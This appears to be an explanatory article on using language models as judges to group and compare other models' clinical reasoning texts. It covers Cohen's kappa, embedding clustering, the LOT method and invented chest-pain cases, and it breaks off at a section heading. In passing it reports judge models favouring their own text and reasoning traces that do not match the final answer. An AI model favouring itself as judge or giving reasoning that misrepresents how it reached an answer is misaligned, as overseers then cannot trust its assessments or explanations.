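# Using a language model to group and compare other models' reasoning, with clinicians as the check

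## What the method is and how it works in outline

A large language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to produce text in reply to a prompt. When researchers give such models clinical cases and ask for a diagnosis or a plan, the models return reasons as well as answers. Checking the reasons takes people far longer than marking the answers. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026) describes one project in which clinicians spent 1,618 hours annotating 13,290 statements from accounts of hospital stays, and another in which physicians needed about ten minutes to assess a summary of a patient's records, while a language model took 22 seconds.

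A judge is a language model that reads, groups, compares or scores texts written by other models, called source models. In this method, a judge sorts the written reasoning of several source models into groups and explains how the models differ, and clinicians check the result. The method has no single standard form, and most of the evidence about judges comes from a simpler task, scoring answers.

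### Three jobs under one name

In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) describe a judge as a function. Its inputs are the text to assess, the criteria, a format (one text at a time, a pair or a list) and sometimes a reference answer. Its output is a score, ranking or label, sometimes with an explanation or suggestions for improvement.

That description covers three jobs of very different difficulty. In scoring, the judge gives a text a mark, such as 4 out of 5 for accuracy. In assignment, the judge picks the label that fits each text from a label set, which is a fixed list of named and defined categories. The hardest job is inventing the groups, where the judge receives texts without labels and has to decide on the categories before sorting the texts into them.

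When a model assigns scores or labels, clinicians can score or label the same texts, and a researcher can count the matches. Groups that the model invents are harder to check because there is no single correct grouping. One reader could reasonably sort explanations of chest pain by the evidence they cite, and another by how cautious they are. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of how mentions of a patient's sexual orientation or religion distort models' medical answers, used a judge to group answers by clinical meaning. The researchers wanted a reasonable grouping, not a uniquely correct one, and checked it by looking through 50 groups by hand.

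*Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on interview transcripts from medical education. GPT-4o agreed with human coders 96% of the time on average when it used categories that people had written. When GPT-4 had to devise the categories itself, 31% of them matched the human ones, 26% were reasonable alternatives and 42% were not reasonable. Both models are now old, so the gap between these results matters more than the exact percentages.

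Newer models still disagree about what the categories should be. *Who Writes the Codebook?* (Tamme, Hantel and Schepers, 2026) gave eight models the same samples of workplace interviews, and the average number of categories ranged from 15 to 25 across models. The study had no human analysis to compare the category systems with, so it could not identify the best one.

Health researchers have quickly taken up language models for scoring texts and assigning labels to them. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a scoping review, a survey that maps how a field uses a method. It found 134 studies: 7 from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026. The largest area was support for clinical decisions, with 54 studies, and 90 of the 134 studies used OpenAI models as judges. The four types of task it lists are scoring one text against written criteria, comparing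 two texts, checking a text against a reference, and assigning a label.

*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) is a second scoping review. It covers 49 studies, 42 of which mainly had the judge score single texts. Neither review has a category for tasks in which the model invents groups, so their figures on judge quality are little evidence of how well a model does this.

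### What the judge reads, and why accuracy is not enough

Reasoning text can be a short explanation that a model gives with its answer, usually because the prompt asks for it, or a long trace that some models write before they answer, in which they work through possibilities and sometimes double back. Neither is a sure record of how the model reached its answer, and a trace may not match the answer that follows it. *CLExEval* (M., Roy and colleagues, 2026), which studied 200 reasoning traces from 40 rare diagnostic cases with the help of expert physicians, reports a 68.6% mismatch between reasoning and output, in which the correct diagnosis appeared in the trace but not in the final answer. A judge that groups traces may therefore find different patterns from one that groups explanations, even for the same models, so a study has to specify which it used.

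Accuracy alone cannot show whether two models chose the same answer for the same reason, and the reason matters when a patient differs from the textbook case. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) gave six models 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and asked each model for the clinical concepts behind its answers. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of the concepts that either model cited.

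Much of the difference between models in the second figure may be ordinary variation from run to run, or variation in wording. When Bolla and colleagues ran the same model ten times on the same question, its lists of concepts overlapped by only about 3% to 14% on average, depending on the model. A count that treats "fast pulse" and "tachycardia" as two concepts would produce numbers like these. Sorting by meaning is supposed to keep different wordings from being counted as different concepts, which is one reason to use a judge instead of a word count.

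Some evidence also suggests that better reasoning goes with more accurate diagnosis. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), which covers ten models and 3,033 model-case pairings, the diagnosis and reasoning scores always differed by less than three points. But the reasoning scores measured quality, based on how closely a text matched an expert panel's reasoning, so two texts with the same score can still contain different arguments.

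### One case, four models

Suppose a research team gives four models an invented case and asks what the doctors should do next. A 58-year-old woman becomes suddenly short of breath two weeks after a knee replacement. Her pulse is 112, her oxygen saturation is 91%, one calf is swollen and her chest X-ray is clear.

| Model | Recommendation | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| A | CT scan of the lung arteries | Recent surgery, a fast pulse and a swollen calf make a clot likely |
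| B | CT scan of the lung arteries | The same findings add up to a high total on the Wells score, a standard points scale for the chance of a clot |
| C | CT scan of the lung arteries | The clear X-ray counts against pneumonia and heart failure, which leaves a clot |
| D | D-dimer blood test first | A normal result would spare her the radiation of a scan |

A real study would have many such cases. The team collects the reasoning texts under the same prompt and sets some cases aside as a held-out set, which nobody uses until the end. The team writes and revises the judge's prompt using the remaining cases, called the development set.

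Next, the team removes the models' names and any phrases that identify them, and shuffles the texts. One reason is self-preference, the tendency of a model acting as judge to favour its own text. Li and colleagues' review of 134 studies lists hiding names, randomising order, controlling length and repeating judgments among the remedies for bias.

The judge then groups the texts, names each group and explains it. On the first run, it labels A, B and C "scan at once" and D "blood test first". The team repeats the run several times with the texts in a new order and gets the same two groups.

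Clinicians who see the groups beside the original texts reject them, because the judge grouped the answers by recommendation rather than by reasoning. The reasoning in A and B is based on risk factors, in C on ruling out alternatives, and in D on the harm of a test. The prompt in *Calibrated?* would probably have produced the same initial grouping, since its rule groups two answers when they share a "core clinical idea" such as a diagnosis or a management plan. That rule suits a study of how much answers vary, but not a study of reasoning.

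So the team revises the prompt to have the judge group the reasoning by type of argument and ignore the final recommendation, and adds examples from the clinicians. The next run yields three groups, which the clinicians accept.

Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, call this stage prototyping. They advise teams to include hard cases as well as a random sample, to test for stability and correctness, and to record the models and prompts they tried and their stopping criterion. There is no universal threshold for "good enough", and a team that has not set its own can keep adjusting the prompt until it likes the result.

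When the team stops revising the method, it freezes the prompt, the version of the judge model, and the label set with its definitions. The judge then assigns the held-out texts to these labels without creating new ones. Clinicians label the same texts without seeing the judge's choices, and their labels serve as something like an answer key for checking the judge's.

The test needs new cases because the team adjusted the prompt until it satisfied the clinicians on the development set, so good agreement on that set partly reflects those adjustments. Even with new cases, the test can fail to show that the label set lacks a category. Tamme and colleagues add a leftover category for relevant material that fits nowhere else, which at least makes such gaps visible.

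Some teams do the human work first. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Qualitative Methods in Health Services Research*, researchers wrote the categories and coded a subset of interview transcripts by hand before building the prompt for GPT-4. This keeps researchers familiar with their material and better able to review the model's later work. It also ties the model to distinctions people have already noticed, although one reason to let a model invent the groups is that it may find others.

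### Reliability, validity and Cohen's kappa

The judge in the example was reliable, because it returned the same unsuitable groups on every early run, but it was not valid, because those groups were not a grouping of the reasoning. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues take this distinction from measurement theory in the social sciences, which links reliability to random error and validity to systematic error. Repeating a run exposes random error but not systematic error, which recurs each time.

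*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) gives a proof that a judge's reliability and quality place no bound on each other, although researchers who study the stability of judges often assume that reliability limits quality. Agreement with accepted labels is also weaker evidence of validity than it looks, because in the same work raters blind to the quality being judged still reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public data sets. Marston and colleagues describe one way this can happen when models code interviews. A model may reach the human coder's label by matching a keyword, then fail on texts where the keyword is misleading.

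Agreement is nonetheless what researchers can measure, and for labels the usual figure is Cohen's kappa. It corrects the agreement between two raters for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of texts on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each answered yes and no at their usual rates but ignored the texts. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

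Suppose the judge and a clinician each read 100 texts and decide whether the text argues by excluding other causes.

| | Clinician: yes | Clinician: no |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: yes | 40 | 10 |
| Judge: no | 10 | 40 |

If two raters agree on 80 of 100 texts, their observed agreement, pₒ, is 0.80. If each answers yes half the time, they would both answer yes by chance on 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the texts and both answer no on another 0.25, so the agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is 0.50. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

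Now suppose that nearly all the texts argue by exclusion. The two raters both answer yes on 78 texts and both answer no on 2. They disagree on the other 20 as before, with each rater alone in answering yes on 10. Raw agreement is still 0.80, but each rater now answers yes 88 times, so chance agreement rises to about 0.79 and kappa falls to about 0.05. A judge that answered yes to every text would have matched the clinician on 88, compared with 80 for the real judge.

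Published results can look quite different when measured by raw agreement and by kappa. The 134-study review by Li and colleagues cites an evaluation of educator dialogues and discharge summaries with raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59, almost the same values as in the first example. Across the 13 studies for which the review gives raw agreement with experts, agreement ranges from 0.66 to 0.96, with a median of 0.83. Across the 10 studies with a kappa, kappa ranges from 0.59 to 0.88, with a median of 0.78. The two medians cannot be compared directly because they come from different sets of studies. Kappa requires both raters to use the same labels, so it cannot compare two groupings that a judge has created from scratch.

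How much any such figure means depends on the human experts in the comparison, and studies often use few or none. In the 49-study review by Li and colleagues, 13 studies involved no human expert, and the other 36 used a median of three. Only 13 of the 49 studies tested the judge for any bias, and none checked whether its judgments stayed stable over time.

Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues add that researchers often treat a judge as validated because earlier studies used it on other tasks. A judge has to be validated for each use, so one that performed well on discharge summaries needs a new test before it sorts diagnostic reasoning.

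The 49-study review distinguishes three kinds of expert check. Experts can produce a reference standard, rate the same texts as the judge, or look over a sample of the judge's output afterwards. The review ranks the first as strongest because the standard is independent of the judge. Clinicians who inspect finished groups are doing the third kind of check, while those who label held-out texts without seeing the judge's choices come much closer to the first.

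## How reasoning texts are sorted into groups

Researchers sort texts by meaning in three main ways. They can list the texts in one prompt and ask a judge model to group them. They can extract features from the texts, turn these into numbers, and group them with an algorithm. Or they can have a model draft a list of themes, let experts edit it, and have a model tag every text with the themes that fit.

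Whatever the method, texts are hard to sort when they are similar in wording but not in clinical meaning, or the reverse. Suppose three models explain how to treat an invented patient, a 61-year-old man with sudden chest pain and raised troponin, a blood marker of heart muscle damage.

| Text | Reasoning |
|---|---|
| W | Tearing chest pain that spreads to the back, with a raised troponin: treat as a heart attack and start heparin |
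| X | Tearing chest pain that spreads to the back, with a raised troponin: treat as a torn aorta and withhold heparin |
| Y | When pain rips through to the shoulder blades, the main artery from the heart may have split, and a blood thinner could kill him |

W and X share most of their words but recommend incompatible treatments. Heparin, a blood thinner, is a usual treatment for a heart attack and can be fatal when the aorta has torn. X and Y share few words, but both infer a torn aorta from the same kind of pain and rule out heparin. A clinician would group X with Y and leave W on its own.

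### One prompt that asks for groups

The prompt in *Calibrated?* is a complete example of the simplest method. The researchers sampled repeated answers to a medical question from one model, then gave the question and the numbered answers to a judge, GPT-5-mini. The judge had to group answers that shared a "core clinical idea", meaning the same diagnosis, drug, drug class, mechanism or management plan, however much their wording or detail differed. It had to separate answers that recommended different diagnoses, different drugs or clearly incompatible plans. It returned a list of groups with the numbers of the answers in each.

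This rule sorts the three texts into the same groups as the clinician's. The rule is less clear about two drugs from one class, because the prompt has one instruction to merge answers that share a drug class and another to separate answers that name different drugs. Morphine and fentanyl are both opioids, but breakdown products of morphine build up when the kidneys fail, so a doctor may accept fentanyl for a patient with kidney failure and refuse morphine. A judge could follow the prompt and put those two answers in the same group or in different groups.

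The prompt also tells the judge to put every answer in exactly one group and to invent no answer numbers. A short program can check whether the judge followed these rules, but not whether the groups make sense. The researchers' manual check of 50 random groups can catch W and X wrongly merged, but not X and Y wrongly separated, because each group would look fine on its own. A reader would have to compare the groups from the same question to notice that error. Even if all 50 groups passed, up to about 6% of all groups could still contain a wrong merger, at the 95% confidence level.

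In this study, the judge marked one random answer from each group as right or wrong, and the researchers gave the same mark to the rest of the group. If W and X were wrongly merged, chance would decide whether both counted as right or both as wrong.

An older, stricter rule comes from *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024). It puts two answers in the same group only if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be true as well. *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* applies this rule to 15 answers for each question about medical images. The same model wrote the answers and classified which pairs were equivalent. Checking every pair would mean 105 comparisons for 15 answers and 499,500 for a thousand reasoning texts.

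Strict entailment also suits short answers better than arguments. Suppose a fourth text repeated X and added that the man's blood pressure differed between his arms. The longer text would entail X, but not the reverse, so the rule would put the two texts in different groups even though they make nearly the same argument. *Calibrated?* avoids this by instructing the judge, in the prompt, to ignore added explanation.

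Grouping one question at a time also makes it hard to compare models across questions. The judge creates new groups for each question, so group 1 for a chest pain case is unrelated to group 1 for a fever case. To find out whether one model argues by exclusion more often than another across 200 cases, a team needs the same categories for all 200.

### Features grouped by embedding

An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands long, that a model computes for a text. Developers train embedding models so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A common measure of how far apart two lists *a* and *b* lie is the cosine distance:

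distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of numbers in the same position, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two lists when drawn as arrows. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the sum is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the distance is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), the sum is 0, so the distance is 1.

Hierarchical clustering turns such distances into groups. The algorithm starts with each text in its own group, merges the two closest groups, and repeats until one group remains. The researcher then chooses which stage's groups to use. Suppose an embedding model placed W and X 0.05 apart, X and Y 0.30 apart, and W and Y 0.35 apart. The algorithm would merge W and X first, and because it never splits a group, no later stage would group X with Y without W. A good embedding model might place X closer to Y, but a team cannot assume that without checking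 pairs like these.

In *The CoT Encyclopedia*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) embed descriptions of reasoning traces (also called chains of thought, or CoT) instead of the traces themselves. They collected traces from three reasoning models on science, general knowledge and mathematics questions. GPT-4o read the traces and proposed criteria for telling them apart, each with two opposite strategies, such as working from the top down or the bottom up.

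This produced 4,057 criteria, many of them near-duplicates. The researchers embedded each criterion together with its two strategies, applied hierarchical clustering and ended with six groups. To stand for each group they chose its medoid, the member closest overall to the other members. An average of the embeddings would not correspond to any criterion a person could read. The six medoids became the dimensions of the analysis:

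| Dimension | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Analytical perspective | Top-down | Bottom-up |
| Scope of approach | Focused | Broad |
| Reasoning type | Inductive | Deductive |
| Idea development | Sequential | Parallel |
| Verification focus | Data-driven | Hypothesis-driven |
| Clarification approach | Iterative | Immediate |

GPT-4o then wrote a detailed description of both patterns for each dimension, and a model labelled every trace A or B on all six dimensions. The algorithm here groups the criteria, not the traces. Each trace gets one of 64 possible six-letter profiles, and traces with the same profile form a group only if the researcher treats them as one.

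Forcing a choice between A and B loses information when a trace starts with one pattern and switches to the other. A bigger problem for clinical use is that these dimensions describe style, so W and X could easily get the same six letters even though one of them would put the patient at risk. A clinical team would need to extract new criteria from clinical cases. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that these would differ from the existing ones, since the method produced a criterion about understanding the user on a test of following instructions, and criteria about ethics and risk on safety tests.

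Four annotators judged the results reasonable in 92% to 97% of cases at each stage, compared with 51% for an analysis using four behaviours predefined by earlier researchers. Each annotator saw a different 25 of the 100 sampled responses, so agreement between annotators on the same response can't be measured. "Reasonable" is also a modest standard, since an annotator might accept a quite different set of six dimensions.

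The dimension names in the table depend partly on how the researchers chose a representative from each group of criteria. When they used other rules, five of the six names stayed the same, but "clarification approach" became "computation style" under one rule and "clarity on steps" under another. These are three different ideas, although they came from the same group of criteria.

Researchers can also group the texts without using the judge. Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026), in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, gave 22 models 11 psychological questionnaires and asked them to explain their answers. They removed stock phrases from the 1,976 explanations, embedded each explanation whole, and used UMAP to reduce each embedding to a few numbers, a method designed to keep neighbours close. They then ran HDBSCAN, an algorithm that treats each dense region of points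 as a group and leaves points in sparse regions ungrouped. The number of groups doesn't have to be set in advance. HDBSCAN found seven groups, which an expert with a background in psychology read and interpreted.

No model judges the explanations in this process, so it avoids the self-preference that model judges can show. But the groups may reflect recurring phrases more than arguments. Even after the researchers removed stock references to the limits of language models, one of the themes they found was that models have no personal experience. In clinical texts, recurring advice to see a doctor could affect the groups in the same way.

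The settings also required each HDBSCAN group to contain at least 150 explanations, while each model supplied about 90 on average. An argument that only one model used would therefore usually be too rare to form a group, even though comparing models is meant to reveal that kind of difference.

The method fails on some clinical texts. *Decoding Complications* tried six embedding models on 9,146 free-text entries from stroke registries, and HDBSCAN left 62% to 71% of the texts ungrouped. The researchers then had a language model work out categories directly from the entries instead of using embeddings.

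### Draft themes, expert edits and tags

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, combine clustering with a drafted list of themes. Their study compares four AI tools on questions that physicians had asked while working. To describe the 620 questions, they had Claude Sonnet 4 suggest key phrases for each one. They clustered the phrases with BERTopic, a software package that usually chains embeddings, UMAP and HDBSCAN. A Gemini model interpreted the clusters as candidate themes, which human experts reviewed and edited. Claude Sonnet 4 then tagged every question with the final themes.

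The clusters in this workflow only suggest themes. Experts review the list of themes before it affects any result, and they can split a theme that combines different ideas or merge themes that cover the same one. A model then tags each text by comparing it with the edited list, so a text that the clustering algorithm misplaced or left out can still get the right tag.

The workflow produced eleven themes, and the most common were "Therapeutics and Toxicity", "Evaluation and Management" and "Diagnosis and Prognosis". These are subjects, which suit a description of questions, but W, X and Y would probably all get the same tags. To group reasoning, a team would have to ask for phrases about how each text argues, such as "infers a torn aorta from the type of pain". This study didn't measure how well the workflow would handle such phrases.

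A closer example is *AI-Assisted Hypothesis Generation for Hospital Quality Improvement* (2026), because it groups a model's own explanations. A model read hospital records and listed avoidable factors that had lengthened a patient's stay or led to a readmission. The team clustered the factors, and a model and a human expert interpreted the clusters together. A model then tagged each factor with zero or more themes. There were 27 themes for long stays and 22 for readmissions.

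The hospital had already done both analyses by hand, at about 100 hours for 25 patients each. The new themes covered all nine categories from that earlier work and added 13 that the manual analyses lacked. Some of the extra readmission themes came from the choice of patients, since the manual analysis had looked only at heart failure and the new one also included lung disease, heart attacks and pneumonia. When the team restricted the results to heart failure, several of those themes largely disappeared. A comparison of source models can show similarly misleading differences if the models answered different cases.

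A reviewer checked the tags on only 30 factors in each of the two analyses. Even if all 30 were correct, the true error rate could still be nearly 10%. The larger weakness is that people who edit a draft may not notice what is missing. In the same project, clinicians who rated the model's factors could also write down any it had missed, but none did, which the researchers attributed to limited time. Having experts write the categories themselves avoids this problem but takes more of their time.

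Editors also need a rule for when to merge two themes. A prompt in *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) has a usable one, written for yes-or-no questions about clinical notes. It instructs a model to merge two candidate concepts if their answers would agree more than 95% of the time, and gives homelessness and housing insecurity as an example of too much overlap. The prompt also excludes vague concepts such as "difficulty", which could mean trouble with money or with walking.

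Drafting labels before assigning texts may improve the groups even when no experts are involved between the two steps. Ong, Arnaout and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Utility of Using Large Language Models to Create Personalized Networks*, compared two ways of grouping clients' statements from psychotherapy transcripts, using a Llama 3.1 model from 2024. In one version, the model grouped the statements and named the groups in a single step. In the other, it drafted a list of labels and then assigned each statement to one or more of them. Raters scored the two-step version higher for clinical relevance (2.04 against 1.94), novelty (1.87 against 1.73) and usefulness (1.92 against 1.67), on a scale with a maximum of 3.

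Those gaps are small, and the raters often disagreed with each other. For the final version of the two-step method, Cohen's kappa on these and similar measures ranged from 0.10 to 0.56. The result is a reason to try two steps, but it does not establish whether they work better. The study also gives a real example of different wording with a shared meaning: burying oneself in work and scrolling endlessly through social media can both be ways to avoid distressing emotions.

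### Choices that change the result

**Number of groups.** Lee and colleagues arrived at six groups by comparing silhouette scores. For one item, let *a* be its average distance to the rest of its own group and *b* its average distance to the nearest other group. The silhouette score is:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

If a text is on average 0.2 away from the other texts in its group and 0.5 away from those in the nearest other group, its score is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. A score near 0 means the text is between two groups, and a negative score means it is closer to another group than to its own. Researchers average the score over all texts, repeat this for different numbers of groups and choose the number with the highest average.

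Even the highest average silhouette score can be low. *Decoding Complications* treats 0.50 as the threshold for adequate groups, but its best average was 0.255, with 60 groups. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026), a study of a social network for AI agents, used the score to choose 48 broad topics for comments and 9 for posts, with averages of 0.160 and 0.130. Different rules can also indicate different numbers of groups for the same texts. In the stroke study, silhouette scores indicated 55 to 60 groups, while the elbow method, which stops adding groups once another one barely tightens them, indicated 20 to 25.

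Some researchers choose the number of groups that recurs most often under different settings. *How Does Science Education Research Respond to Sociopolitical Change?* (2026) compared 90 versions of a topic model and chose 11 topics, the most frequent result. This is better than trusting a single run, but a number can also recur because some other setting was never varied. *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026) ran BERTopic on about 271,000 Reddit documents six times, requesting from 10 to 15 topics, and five of the six runs gave identical results with only five usable topics. The minimum group size was 541 in every run, and it limited the number of groups far more than the number requested did.

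None of these rules depends on which distinctions matter to a clinician. Two groups are enough for W, X and Y because the choice about heparin separates them. A team studying why models suspect a torn aorta might need more groups. It makes sense to use the scores to find a few candidate numbers of groups, then have clinicians read the groups each number produces.

**One group or several per text.** The prompt in *Calibrated?* allows one group per answer, which works when an answer is a single diagnosis or drug, but a reasoning text often contains several arguments. Ong and colleagues let a statement belong to more than one group. In their example, a client has not started dating again because of doubts about being ready for a relationship, which fits both avoidance of romance and difficulty acting under uncertainty.

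*TrajOnco* (2026), a system for detecting cancer early from health records, prompts a model for exactly five non-overlapping themes, then lets each patient's summary match none, one or several of them. These instructions are compatible because one patient's history can contain several distinct themes. But when a summary can match several themes, the themes' shares no longer add up to 100%, and the adjusted Rand index, a common measure of how closely two groupings match, does not apply in its usual form.

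Longer texts tend to get more tags because they have room for more arguments. Models differ a good deal in how much they write. In the study by Feng and colleagues, GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons with other tools. If a judge tagged those answers by type of argument, GPT-5.5 might appear to use fewer types only because it wrote less. A team can check for this by comparing texts of similar length, or by having the judge tag only the main argument.

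Length also limits how many traces fit in a prompt. Lee and colleagues allowed traces of up to 32,768 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so ten traces at the limit would total about 330,000 tokens. A single embedding of such a trace would blend all its arguments into one list of numbers. Extracting short features first avoids both problems, but the extraction prompt determines which differences are kept. For example, features limited to reasoning strategies may leave out the heparin, and features limited to medical topics may leave out the decision to withhold it.

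Groups made from short texts may not be as good when made from long ones. Ong and colleagues had people rate themes from 15-minute segments of therapy, to keep the work manageable, but produced the final themes from full hour-long sessions.

When a judge reads a list of texts and invents groups, the texts near the top can shape the categories for the rest. If W came first, the judge might start a group for tearing chest pain and add X to it. If Y came first, the first group might be about the danger of blood thinners, and X would fit there. If a long list is split into batches, the judge may also invent different categories for each batch. Drafting one list of labels and applying it to every text keeps the categories the same throughout assignment, though the order of the texts can still affect the draft.

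The distances between embeddings do not depend on the order of the texts, but UMAP involves random steps, so the groups can change from run to run. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers and companion chatbots, fixed the random seed, the number that determines those steps. Fixing the seed lets other researchers reproduce the groups, but it does not show that another seed would give the same ones.

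HDBSCAN often leaves a large share of texts without a group. In the study of companion chatbots, it left out 6,435 of 17,053 quotations (38%), and the researchers did not interpret these as topics. In the study of science education, the analysis excluded about a third of the papers. Dropping so many texts is risky when the aim is to compare models, because unusual reasoning is the most likely to fall in a sparse region and be left out.

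Forcing every text into a group hides how many texts fit none. In *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, HDBSCAN at first left out 39.7% of the comments and 49.9% of the posts because they were not close enough to any topic. The researchers then moved each one to the nearest topic. The prompt in *Calibrated?* also requires every answer to be in a group, but this does less harm because the judge can create a group for a single answer.

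Some methods handle leftover texts more carefully. The science education researchers gave a leftover paper a topic only when two representations of it, one based on its distinctive words and one on its meaning, pointed to the same topic. *ReadingMachine* (2026), a method for summarising large collections of documents, uses clusters only as a starting point for themes, then adds the ungrouped claims back and revises the themes to account for them. A team comparing models should also count the leftovers for each model separately. If four models supply 100 texts each and 40 texts fit no group, the overall rate is 10% whether each model contributed ten of them or one model contributed all 40.

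## How differences between models are described and tested

After grouping the reasoning texts, a judge can describe how the models differ, for example that Model C rules out other diagnoses more often than Model A. Such a description is only a hypothesis, because a judge that has to name a difference will name one even if the models barely differ. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) compared a Llama 2 model with a copy that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. On prompts about personality and values, GPT-5 wrote 135 descriptions of how the two models differed, none of which passed a test on new texts.

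A description can be tested if it predicts something about texts the judge has not read. If Model C rules out more diagnoses than Model A, someone who counts the ruled-out diagnoses in new texts, without knowing which model wrote them, should be able to tell C's texts from A's more often than chance. Researchers have developed several versions of this test, mostly on everyday prompts, mathematics, science and computer code.

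*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024), an early example, had GPT-4o read paired answers from two models and propose traits with a low and a high end, such as formal and friendly. Two cheaper models then judged which answer in each new pair ranked higher on each trait. The researchers dropped a trait if the judges barely agreed (a Cohen's kappa below 0.2) or if it did little to distinguish the two models. GPT-4o then looked for new traits in the pairs that the existing traits misclassified.

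In a comparison of Llama 3 70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, the traits identified the source model 80% of the time but predicted which answer users preferred only 61% of the time. On a set of answers by people and ChatGPT, the method found most of the differences that 200 human annotators had reported, but it missed the important one that ChatGPT may make up facts.

### LOT: features that tell two models apart

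LOT, short for LLM-proposed Open Taxonomy, applies a similar procedure to long reasoning traces. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, designed it to build a list of features while learning to distinguish two models:

1. The judge reads two traces on the same question, one from each model, and knows which model wrote which. It names and defines features that set them apart.
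2. The judge marks these features in traces on other questions.
3. A logistic classifier, a simple statistical model, learns to predict the source model from the marks.
4. The program tries the classifier on another pair. If the classifier gets a source wrong, the judge compares those two traces and adds new features, and the program returns to step 2.
5. Training stops after 20 iterations in a row without a new feature, or when the program reaches a maximum number of samples.

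Like the CoT Encyclopedia, LOT takes its features from the traces instead of a ready-made list, but it adds a feature only when it needs one to tell the two models apart.

The judge can mark features in two ways. For a presence vector, it records 1 if a feature occurs anywhere in the trace and 0 if it doesn't. For a frequency vector, it labels the trace sentence by sentence, and the program counts how often each feature occurs. Suppose the features are ruling out a diagnosis, using a risk score and rechecking an earlier step, and two invented traces look like this:

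| Trace | Presence vector | Frequency vector |
|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 0, 1) | (4, 0, 1) |
| Q | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 6) |

The two traces have the same presence vector, although P mostly rules out diagnoses and Q mostly rechecks its own work. The classifier turns a vector into the probability that Model A wrote the trace:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃))

Here x₁ to x₃ are the numbers in the vector, and the classifier learns the constant b and the weights w₁ to w₃ from the training traces. With b = 0, a weight of 0.5 for ruling out a diagnosis and a weight of −0.5 for rechecking, the frequency vectors give a probability of 0.82 for P and 0.08 for Q. The presence vectors give 0.50 for both, which is no better than chance. But the frequency counts, like tags, tend to rise with the length of the text.

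Chen and colleagues collected 24,444 traces from 12 open models on five sets of questions in science, mathematics and code. Llama 3.3 70B was the judge. Each source model had a neutral codename, such as "Omelet" for Phi-4 Reasoning Plus, so that the judge could not use prior information about the models. The researchers trained LOT on 75% to 80% of each question set and tested it on the rest.

LOT identified the source of 80% to 100% of test traces when the two models differed substantially in size, base model or specialist subject. It did worse on similar models. Its accuracy in distinguishing AceReason from the model it was fine-tuned from was only 65% on mathematics questions, where guessing would give 50%. The 100% result, for AceReason against Phi-4 Reasoning Plus on science questions, comes from only about 40 test questions.

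How often a model used each strategy was sometimes much more informative than whether it used the strategy at all. On the same science questions, presence vectors separated AceReason from Magistral Small with 55% accuracy, compared with 88% for frequency vectors. The two models seem to use much the same strategies, but at different rates.

In the comparisons of Qwen3 models of different sizes, LOT beat three alternatives:

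| Alternative | LOT's average advantage in accuracy |
|---|---|
| The judge guesses the source after reading labelled examples | 23.8% |
| The judge writes and revises its own decision rules | 19.6% |
| The judge marks four behaviours that researchers chose in advance, such as backtracking | 11.7% |

The features are readable. For example, smaller Qwen3 models often re-evaluated the same information and ended up reasoning in circles. Seed-Coder, a model fine-tuned to reason about code, wrote Python functions to solve 20% of the mathematics problems. Five runs on one pair of models, each with a different random seed, produced mostly the same themes.

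Chen and colleagues also tested whether the features affect a model's answers. For each feature, they calculated an odds ratio on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions:

odds ratio = (odds of a correct answer with the feature) / (odds of a correct answer without it)

For the Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, checking a solution against the answer options had an odds ratio of 2.78. Most features that were more common in the largest Qwen3 model were also associated with correct answers in the smaller ones. The researchers had four smaller models summarise their own traces as lists of steps, add or remove steps according to the odds ratios, and expand the lists back into full traces. This brought their reasoning closer to the largest model's style.

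Accuracy rose by 3.3% to 5.7% for three of the four models. The 1.7-billion-parameter model did worse with the edited traces than with its original ones, apparently because summarising them lost too much. It still did better with the edited traces than with traces it had summarised and expanded without edits. This is good evidence that some of the features matter for answering science questions, although the odds ratios came from the same question set as the test.

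The largest model wrote out the structure of molecules more often than the 8-billion-parameter model did, but its answers were less likely to be correct when it did so (odds ratio 0.43).

The human check of LOT's features was limited. The researchers read example traces for several features and sorted the features from the five runs into themes, but they did not measure how often people agreed with the judge's marks. The classifier's high accuracy can't replace that measurement, because the classifier can tell models apart using marks that are consistent but wrong. A judge that only matched keywords, as in Marston and colleagues' example, could still separate two models, but the names of its features would mislead clinicians.

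### Testing a description on unseen texts

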